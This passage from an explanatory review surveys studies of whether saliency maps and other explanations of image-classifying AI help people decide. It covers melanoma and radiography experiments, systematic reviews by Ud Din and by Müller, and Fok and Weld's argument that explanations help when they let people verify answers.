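Explanations that went beyond a heatmap had a better result with skin lesions. In a 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues built a system to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Dermatologists annotated training images with the established features that separate the two, and the system learned to detect them. Its explanations named the features behind each diagnosis in words and marked where they were.

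The explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. But dermatologists were not significantly more accurate with the explanations than with the AI's prediction alone (P = 0.34).

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) then tested an improved version with 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed eight images of melanomas and eight of moles while seeing the AI's predictions. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images while seeing the AI's explanations as well.

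| | Balanced accuracy with the prediction | With the prediction and explanation | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| 51 who took part online | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| 25 who took part on site | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a doctor identifies correctly. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so the average gain of 2.8 percentage points is slightly less than half an image per person.

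Several differences between the two studies could explain why only the 2025 study found a significant gain. Its system was more accurate (86.5% against 81%) and showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, while the 2024 version listed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones. Participants in 2025 also only had to diagnose lesions, whereas those in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and trust.

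The order of the tests weakens the 2025 result. Everyone worked without explanations first, and no group repeated the test without them, so some of the gain could come from practice or closer attention the second time. Chanda and colleagues think participants are unlikely to have remembered the images, since other research shows that doctors are poor at recognising scans they have seen before. Practice could still explain some of the gain.

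No group saw the marked regions without the words, so the experiment is evidence for the combined explanation but can't show whether the regions contributed anything. A plain heatmap would lack the named features, which Chanda and colleagues designed to close the interpretability gap.

The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point.

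| Average fixations per image | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Prediction and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they saw an explanation. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations but did not benefit more or less from the explanations than others did. Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as mental effort. Eye tracking can't show why someone looked at a point, and a screen with an explanation also has more to look at.

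In the same data, the dermatologists disagreed with the AI in 109 of 753 tracked cases without explanations and in 95 with them, a drop of about two percentage points. Simply accepting more of the AI's answers could have raised their accuracy by at most that amount. Their accuracy rose by 2.8 points, which suggests that they also became slightly better at choosing when to disagree. This evidence is tentative because the tracked cases cover only about 60% of the diagnoses.

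### Seeing the heatmap before the diagnosis

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed participants the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, reversing the usual order. They tested 94 people, 54 of them student radiographers and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some cases report on them. Each participant looked at three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, chosen at random from 21, and decided whether there was a pathology such as a fracture. They answered before seeing any AI output, again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap on each image, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence.

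The researchers deliberately used an AI that had done well in the laboratory but did badly on these more realistic images, getting only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

| Accuracy | Before AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Qualified radiographers | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| Both groups, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Both groups, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
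| Both groups, pathology present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| Both groups, no pathology | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The heatmap did not help even when the AI was right, and it significantly lowered accuracy when there was a pathology. The study's text reports a drop from 65.9% to 57.6%, which is larger than the drop in the table, apparently because the text averages the results for students and radiographers as if the groups were the same size.

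A heatmap that comes before the diagnosis is hard to interpret. A bright patch on the wrist could mean that the AI detected a fracture there or that it examined the wrist and classified it as normal. Someone who has correctly identified a fracture elsewhere may doubt that answer because of the patch.

Students reported changing their minds more often than radiographers did, after 23.5% of heatmaps compared with 14.3%, and after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses compared with 19.3%. On examinations where the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points from their first answer to their last, while radiographers' fell by 4.3 points.

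The gain after the diagnosis may not be entirely due to the AI. Participants judged the heatmaps one image at a time but gave their last answer about the whole examination, after seeing every image in it, and a fracture that is invisible from one angle can be obvious from another.

The low scores before any AI output are another reason for caution. Students reported a pathology in about 63% of the images that had one and 60% of those that did not, so they could barely tell the two apart. Over 40% of participants used a phone, and none had normal clinical information about the patient. The published total for correct answers after the heatmap is also 383, while the separate counts for students and radiographers add up to 362, so small differences in the table mean little. The finding that students switched more often is better supported, since the groups differed significantly for both heatmaps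 and diagnoses.

### What 51 clinical studies measured

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. They found 51, of which 37 used attribution methods. Grad-CAM was the most common, with 20 studies.

The next table covers all kinds of explanation and counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

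| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanation understandable | 33 | 76% |
| Clinicians trusted the AI or felt confident | 33 | 73% |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful | 22 | 91% |
| The explanation protected against AI errors | 6 | 33% |

Clinicians tend to like explanations, but their reports of their own understanding can be misleading. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output.

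The 68% for decisions doesn't measure how often explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction alone, because the review counts a study as positive if clinicians did better than a baseline without explanations or without any AI. One of its examples is the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the prediction. The review says elsewhere that the maps added no significant benefit in that study. For attribution methods, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the effect on decisions and over-reliance is unclear, and that the more rigorous studies seldom found a gain in accuracy.

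Only six studies directly tested protection against AI errors. The two with positive results used displays meant to make clinicians think harder. One showed similar past cases, and the other gave evidence for and against a diagnosis. In another study, ten clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of cases even when the researchers had deliberately chosen examples the AI got wrong.

The review favors explanations based on examples or medical concepts over heatmaps. Its strongest evidence for examples is an experiment in which 118 people gave higher ratings to images altered to change the AI's diagnosis than to LIME or LRP maps. However, the review acknowledges that these participants were not medical experts, and the advantages it reports were in understanding, trust and satisfaction.

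### How the review graded the studies

Ud Din and colleagues graded each study's risk of bias, the risk that its methods had distorted its results. They used the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool, a checklist with five criteria for each type of study, then adjusted the grade for the number of clinicians.

| Grade | Criteria met | Adjustment for size | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4 or 5 | No change with 20 or more clinicians | 8 |
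| Moderate risk | 3 | 10 to 19 clinicians lead to this grade | 13 |
| High risk | 0 to 2 | Fewer than 10 clinicians always lead to this grade | 31 |

The counts add up to 52, so the review seems to have counted one study twice. The error doesn't change the conclusion that most of the evidence is weak.

Because of the adjustment, a "high risk of bias" rating partly reflects a study's size. A study with eight radiologists could meet all five criteria and still get the worst grade. Its small sample would make the result imprecise, but wouldn't necessarily skew it in favour of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues call their thresholds somewhat arbitrary and acknowledge that the checklist discourages summary scores like theirs.

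One of the eight studies graded low-risk was a survey that didn't measure decisions. In it, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as understandable and trustworthy.

The review also missed some of the best evidence. It reports no randomised controlled trials, although Jabbour and colleagues had published one with 457 clinicians in 2023. The largest study in the review had 118 participants. The review also does not cite either dermatology study, the radiography study or the work on diabetic retinopathy. Adding them would give a mixed result, since the 2025 dermatology study found a gain.

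In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues, 2026), 21 specialists rated how well heatmaps of retinal scans matched a model's diagnosis. They gave the highest ratings to the researchers' own method, which marks places that differ from the scan as a whole. Beforehand, one ophthalmologist and one AI specialist had removed methods whose maps looked poor or marked anatomically implausible places. The researchers state that the ratings reflect clinical plausibility and not how the model works.

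## What the experiments have in common and where they differ

Saliency maps helped people discover that a network used snow to tell huskies from wolves, but made them worse at guessing another network's wrong answers. Müller looked through 68 user studies, collected in February 2024, for conditions that could explain such differences. They include many of the experiments described so far, among them HIVE, the accept-or-reject test with everyday and dog photographs, and both studies of dog classifiers with planted faults.

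### Why the counts overlap

According to Müller, 47 of the studies compared maps with a baseline without explanations.

| Result reported | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| Some null effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Some cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The counts add up to 73 because a study appears in every row where it has at least one result. The experiment on diabetic eye damage appears in all three rows because its heatmaps helped with diseased eyes, hurt with healthy ones and left overall accuracy about the same. In Müller's list, only nine studies showed benefits alone, and 12 showed null effects alone.

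Müller warns against reading much into the percentages, because a small benefit in one condition counts as much as a large benefit in all of them. The 55.3% is therefore not the chance that a map will help. The null effects are just as hard to interpret, because a study with six people per group, like the one with oracle maps, will miss most real effects.

Some of the baselines were also weak. Elsewhere in the review, Müller counts only 38 studies that had a condition without explanations. The list of studies shows a benefit for all four HIVE entries, although HIVE compared people's scores with what they would have scored by guessing. It also shows a benefit for the 2020 dog-classifier study, whose paper doesn't describe a group without maps.

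### Right and wrong predictions

Müller's main finding is that a map's effect depends on the task and on whether the model is right. In AI-focused tasks, maps helped mostly when the model was wrong, while in image-focused tasks they helped mostly when it was right.

The proposed reason is that maps serve a different purpose in each type of task. In an AI-focused task, a map should help people notice what the model does wrong. People tend to assume that images that are easy for them are also easy for the model, and a highlight in an odd place can correct that assumption. In an image-focused task, a map should help people find the evidence in the image, which it can do only if the model used the right evidence.

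There are exceptions in both directions. Maps did not help people predict when a network would confuse two kinds of fox, and HIVE's participants accepted most wrong predictions. Müller suggests that the maps in these studies looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. In the other direction, maps of correct predictions helped some developers realise that a model can be right and still have a fault.

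The evidence for image-focused tasks is thinner than Müller's summary suggests. It consists of the experiment with ophthalmologists and four experiments in which people learned to tell similar categories apart. Two of those four are the leaf tasks, where people predicted a network's answers, and Müller lists these as AI-focused. In the other two, learners saw maps for the correct label only, so the experiment with ophthalmologists is the only image-focused one that compares right and wrong predictions.

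The whole pattern could also arise if maps changed how willing people are to agree with the model. Maps that make doctors agree more often would help only when the model is right, and maps that make people doubt a model would help only when it is wrong. Researchers would have to report discrimination ($d'$) as well as accuracy to rule this out, and few do.

### The choice of map mattered less than the task

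Müller was surprised by how little difference the attribution method made, although 18 of the 38 studies with more than one version of a map found a difference in performance. Another nine found none, and 11 did not compare the versions. Seven of the 18 showed people only the fragments of a photograph that the method had marked and asked them to name what was in it. The choice of fragments obviously matters in that task, but few people use maps that way.

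In other tasks, even deliberately distorted maps often made no difference. Müller cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which people estimated age from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps, presumably because they already knew where to look and had trouble judging age from wrinkles.

The method matters more when people need to know the location. In a chess study by Puri and colleagues, experienced players chose better moves with one kind of map and worse moves with two others, which marked too few or too many positions. The line chart experiment fits this too, since participants had only the highlight to guide them and did worse when it was misplaced.

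Twenty-five studies compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, and the ordinary maps did worse in 19 of them (76%). Müller points out that researchers often design such studies to bring out the strengths of a new method. For example, the concept-based method CRAFT did much better on huskies and wolves in its inventors' experiment than in another group's.

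Müller thinks it is promising to combine maps, which show where a model looked, with concepts, which show what it found there. But people also have to use that information, and in *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that the AI had included the background of a scene.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

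Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They offer this as the reason explanations so often fail.

The main example is a maze. The AI marks the maze as solvable and draws a path through it. A person can check the path in seconds, even though finding one can take a long time. If the path runs through a wall, the person knows to reject it and solve the maze alone. The check can confirm that a way through exists but can't rule one out, because a different path might work.

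If people could check every answer perfectly, their accuracy with the AI would be

$$a + (1-a)\,s$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $s$ is the person's accuracy on the problems the AI gets wrong. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80% of the time. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Even a very poor adviser is useful if its good answers are easy to recognise.

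Most saliency maps don't allow such a check. Highlighting a dog's face doesn't show whether the dog is a malamute or an Eskimo dog. When a model makes a mistake for a reason that looks credible, Fok and Weld call it "plausible but wrong". They call the opposite case "right for the wrong reason". If a heatmap for lung cancer marks something outside the lung, the doctor has reason to doubt the model, but the patient may still have cancer. The doctor then has to make the diagnosis from scratch and saves no time.

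An explanation may also have to cover the alternatives. When someone must decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that showing the path to the recommended exit would not help much, but showing the paths to all three would. The bird experiments are consistent with this, since people judged labels better when they saw photographs of several candidate species.

Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results. They judge that in five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people may have done just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

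The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence. Only two of the 29 results, HIVE and the accept-or-reject test, involve saliency maps. The standard is also high, because people could make better decisions with a map than without one and still perform worse than the AI.

A highlight can sometimes help users check a model's answer. If a model answers a question about a scanned document and draws a box around the words it used, the user can read them. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), participants gave an average rating of 6 to the statement that this box helped them verify the answer, and 4.94 to the statement that the explanations highlighted relevant evidence. These ratings are opinions and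 don't measure accuracy.

### Maps as teaching feedback

Saliency maps have also helped people learn to recognise things for themselves. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught Mechanical Turk workers to identify five species of butterfly, three retinal conditions or three Chinese characters. Each worker guessed the category of 20 images. After each guess, some workers saw only the correct label, while others also saw a heatmap for that label, which alternated with the image every half second. The heatmaps came from class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM.

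All the workers then classified 20 new images without maps or feedback. About 40 people took part in each condition.

| Test accuracy | Label only | Label and map | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 20% |
| Retinal scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 33% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 33% |

The gain was about 12 points for the scans and the characters but only 2 for the butterflies. The scans were probably the least familiar images, and their signs of disease are small and well localised, so showing a beginner where to look can help a lot.

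Mac Aodha and colleagues also tested an algorithm that chose which images to teach with, favouring typical images whose maps were easy to read. When the images were shown with maps, the algorithm raised accuracy on retinal scans to 72.4% but lowered it to 46.4% on Chinese characters, where its fourth example was a very untypical character that seems to have confused everyone. The choice of examples can apparently matter as much as the map.

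No group saw control maps, so a flickering highlight may have helped just by making people look longer. An experiment by Wang and Vasconcelos, which Müller also counts as category learning, addresses this. Learners studied pairs of photographs of two similar warblers, with the regions that distinguish the species lit up and the rest darkened. They later identified 95% of new birds correctly. Learners who saw the whole photographs got 77% right, and those who saw random regions lit up got 60%, so the content of the highlights clearly mattered.

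Those highlights were more specific than an ordinary saliency map, because they marked what separates one species from another. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) reported an earlier experiment of this kind, which included a group shown ordinary Grad-CAM maps. Test accuracy was 71.1% without explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 78.8% with highlighted regions that distinguish the two birds. None of the differences reached the usual threshold for significance.

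The category-learning result is consistent with Fok and Weld, who limit their claim to advised decisions and say that explanations may help people learn or find faults in a model. A learner who has just been told the correct label has nothing to verify, so the result shows that maps can be useful for purposes other than verification.

Müller's explanation is that a map helps when knowing where to look is enough to work out the rest. This covers more cases, fitting the successes with the snow behind the wolves, the chess moves and the retinal scans, as well as the failure with the foxes. But it has the same weakness as Fok and Weld's account. Müller inferred what each task required of people from published descriptions of the studies, and acknowledges that this leaves room for interpretation and error. A fairer test would be to choose two tasks that look alike and predict which one depends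 on location before giving people maps for both.

### Adding maps to named concepts

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested what saliency maps add when people already have an explanation in words. They used a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates whether named features are present and then predicts from those estimates alone. For skin images, it used 22 clinical features, such as "plaque" and "scale".

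Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All saw the model's diagnosis and its features, and could change any feature with a slider to see whether the diagnosis changed. Half also had saliency maps.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Melanomas identified | 83.3% | 93.3% |
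| Keratoses identified | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Agreement with the model | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| Changes made with the sliders | 82 | 11 |

The group with saliency maps got 49 out of 60 diagnoses correct, against 45 for the group without them. The P value of 0.09 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement; a two-tailed test would give roughly 0.18. With six people in each group, one or two better dermatologists could explain the difference. The result is still mildly encouraging, because the group with maps did not agree with the model more often, so over-reliance can't explain its higher score.

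In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Furby and colleagues reported the results separately for people who did and didn't use the sliders. With an accurate model, both subgroups with maps chose the best move 83.4% of the time, compared with 83.8% and 86.6% without maps. With a less accurate model, the subgroups with maps scored 86.6% and 83.5%, compared with 84.3% and 75.7% without. Each group had only 13 people before this split, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

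### Who took part, and which models they used

In Müller's review, 61.8% of the studies tested lay people, and another 16.2% did not describe their participants but probably tested lay people too. Only 8.8% tested experts in the subject of the images, and 5.9% tested experts in AI. Most studies used everyday photographs that anyone can recognise, so a map had little chance of helping with an image-focused task. Only 52.9% reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. Müller deliberately included weak studies to cover a wide range of conditions, so the review is more useful for identifying factors that may matter than for estimating the size of their effects.

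Another limitation is that most of the studies used convolutional networks such as ResNet, VGG and Inception, and 57.4% used Grad-CAM. Vision transformers and vision-language models, which work with both images and text, have since become common, but there is much less evidence about decisions people make with their maps. The 2025 experiment on choosing a model included a vision transformer, but used hand-picked images. Schneider tested maps from the vision-language model CLIP, but asked people to rank them rather than make decisions with them.

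There is reason to think that maps from these models will have some of the same problems. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, examine why a map for the word "cat" may highlight a dog. CLIP represents each word as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and related words point in similar directions. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions for "cat" and "dog". If an attribution method responds linearly to the text, then

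$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + R$$

where $V_{\text{cat}}$ and $V_{\text{dog}}$ are the maps for the two words on the same photograph and $R$ comes from whatever is specific to "cat". Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.59 and was never zero. A map for an absent object therefore usually contains a faint copy of the map for the object that is there. Bilgiç and colleagues reduce the problem by removing the shared part of the word's direction before they compute the map. HIVE's participants faced a similar difficulty with a convolutional network, when maps for rival species marked the same bird.

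The clearest recent result about decisions with vision-language models comes from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which did not use saliency maps. Participants judged a model's answers to questions about images they could not see, as a blind user might have to. They all read the model's written explanation, and some also saw a quality score. The score combined automatic checks of whether the details in the explanation were in the image and whether they supported the model's answer over the alternatives. It raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. Fok and Weld's account would predict this, although here another model did most of the checking.
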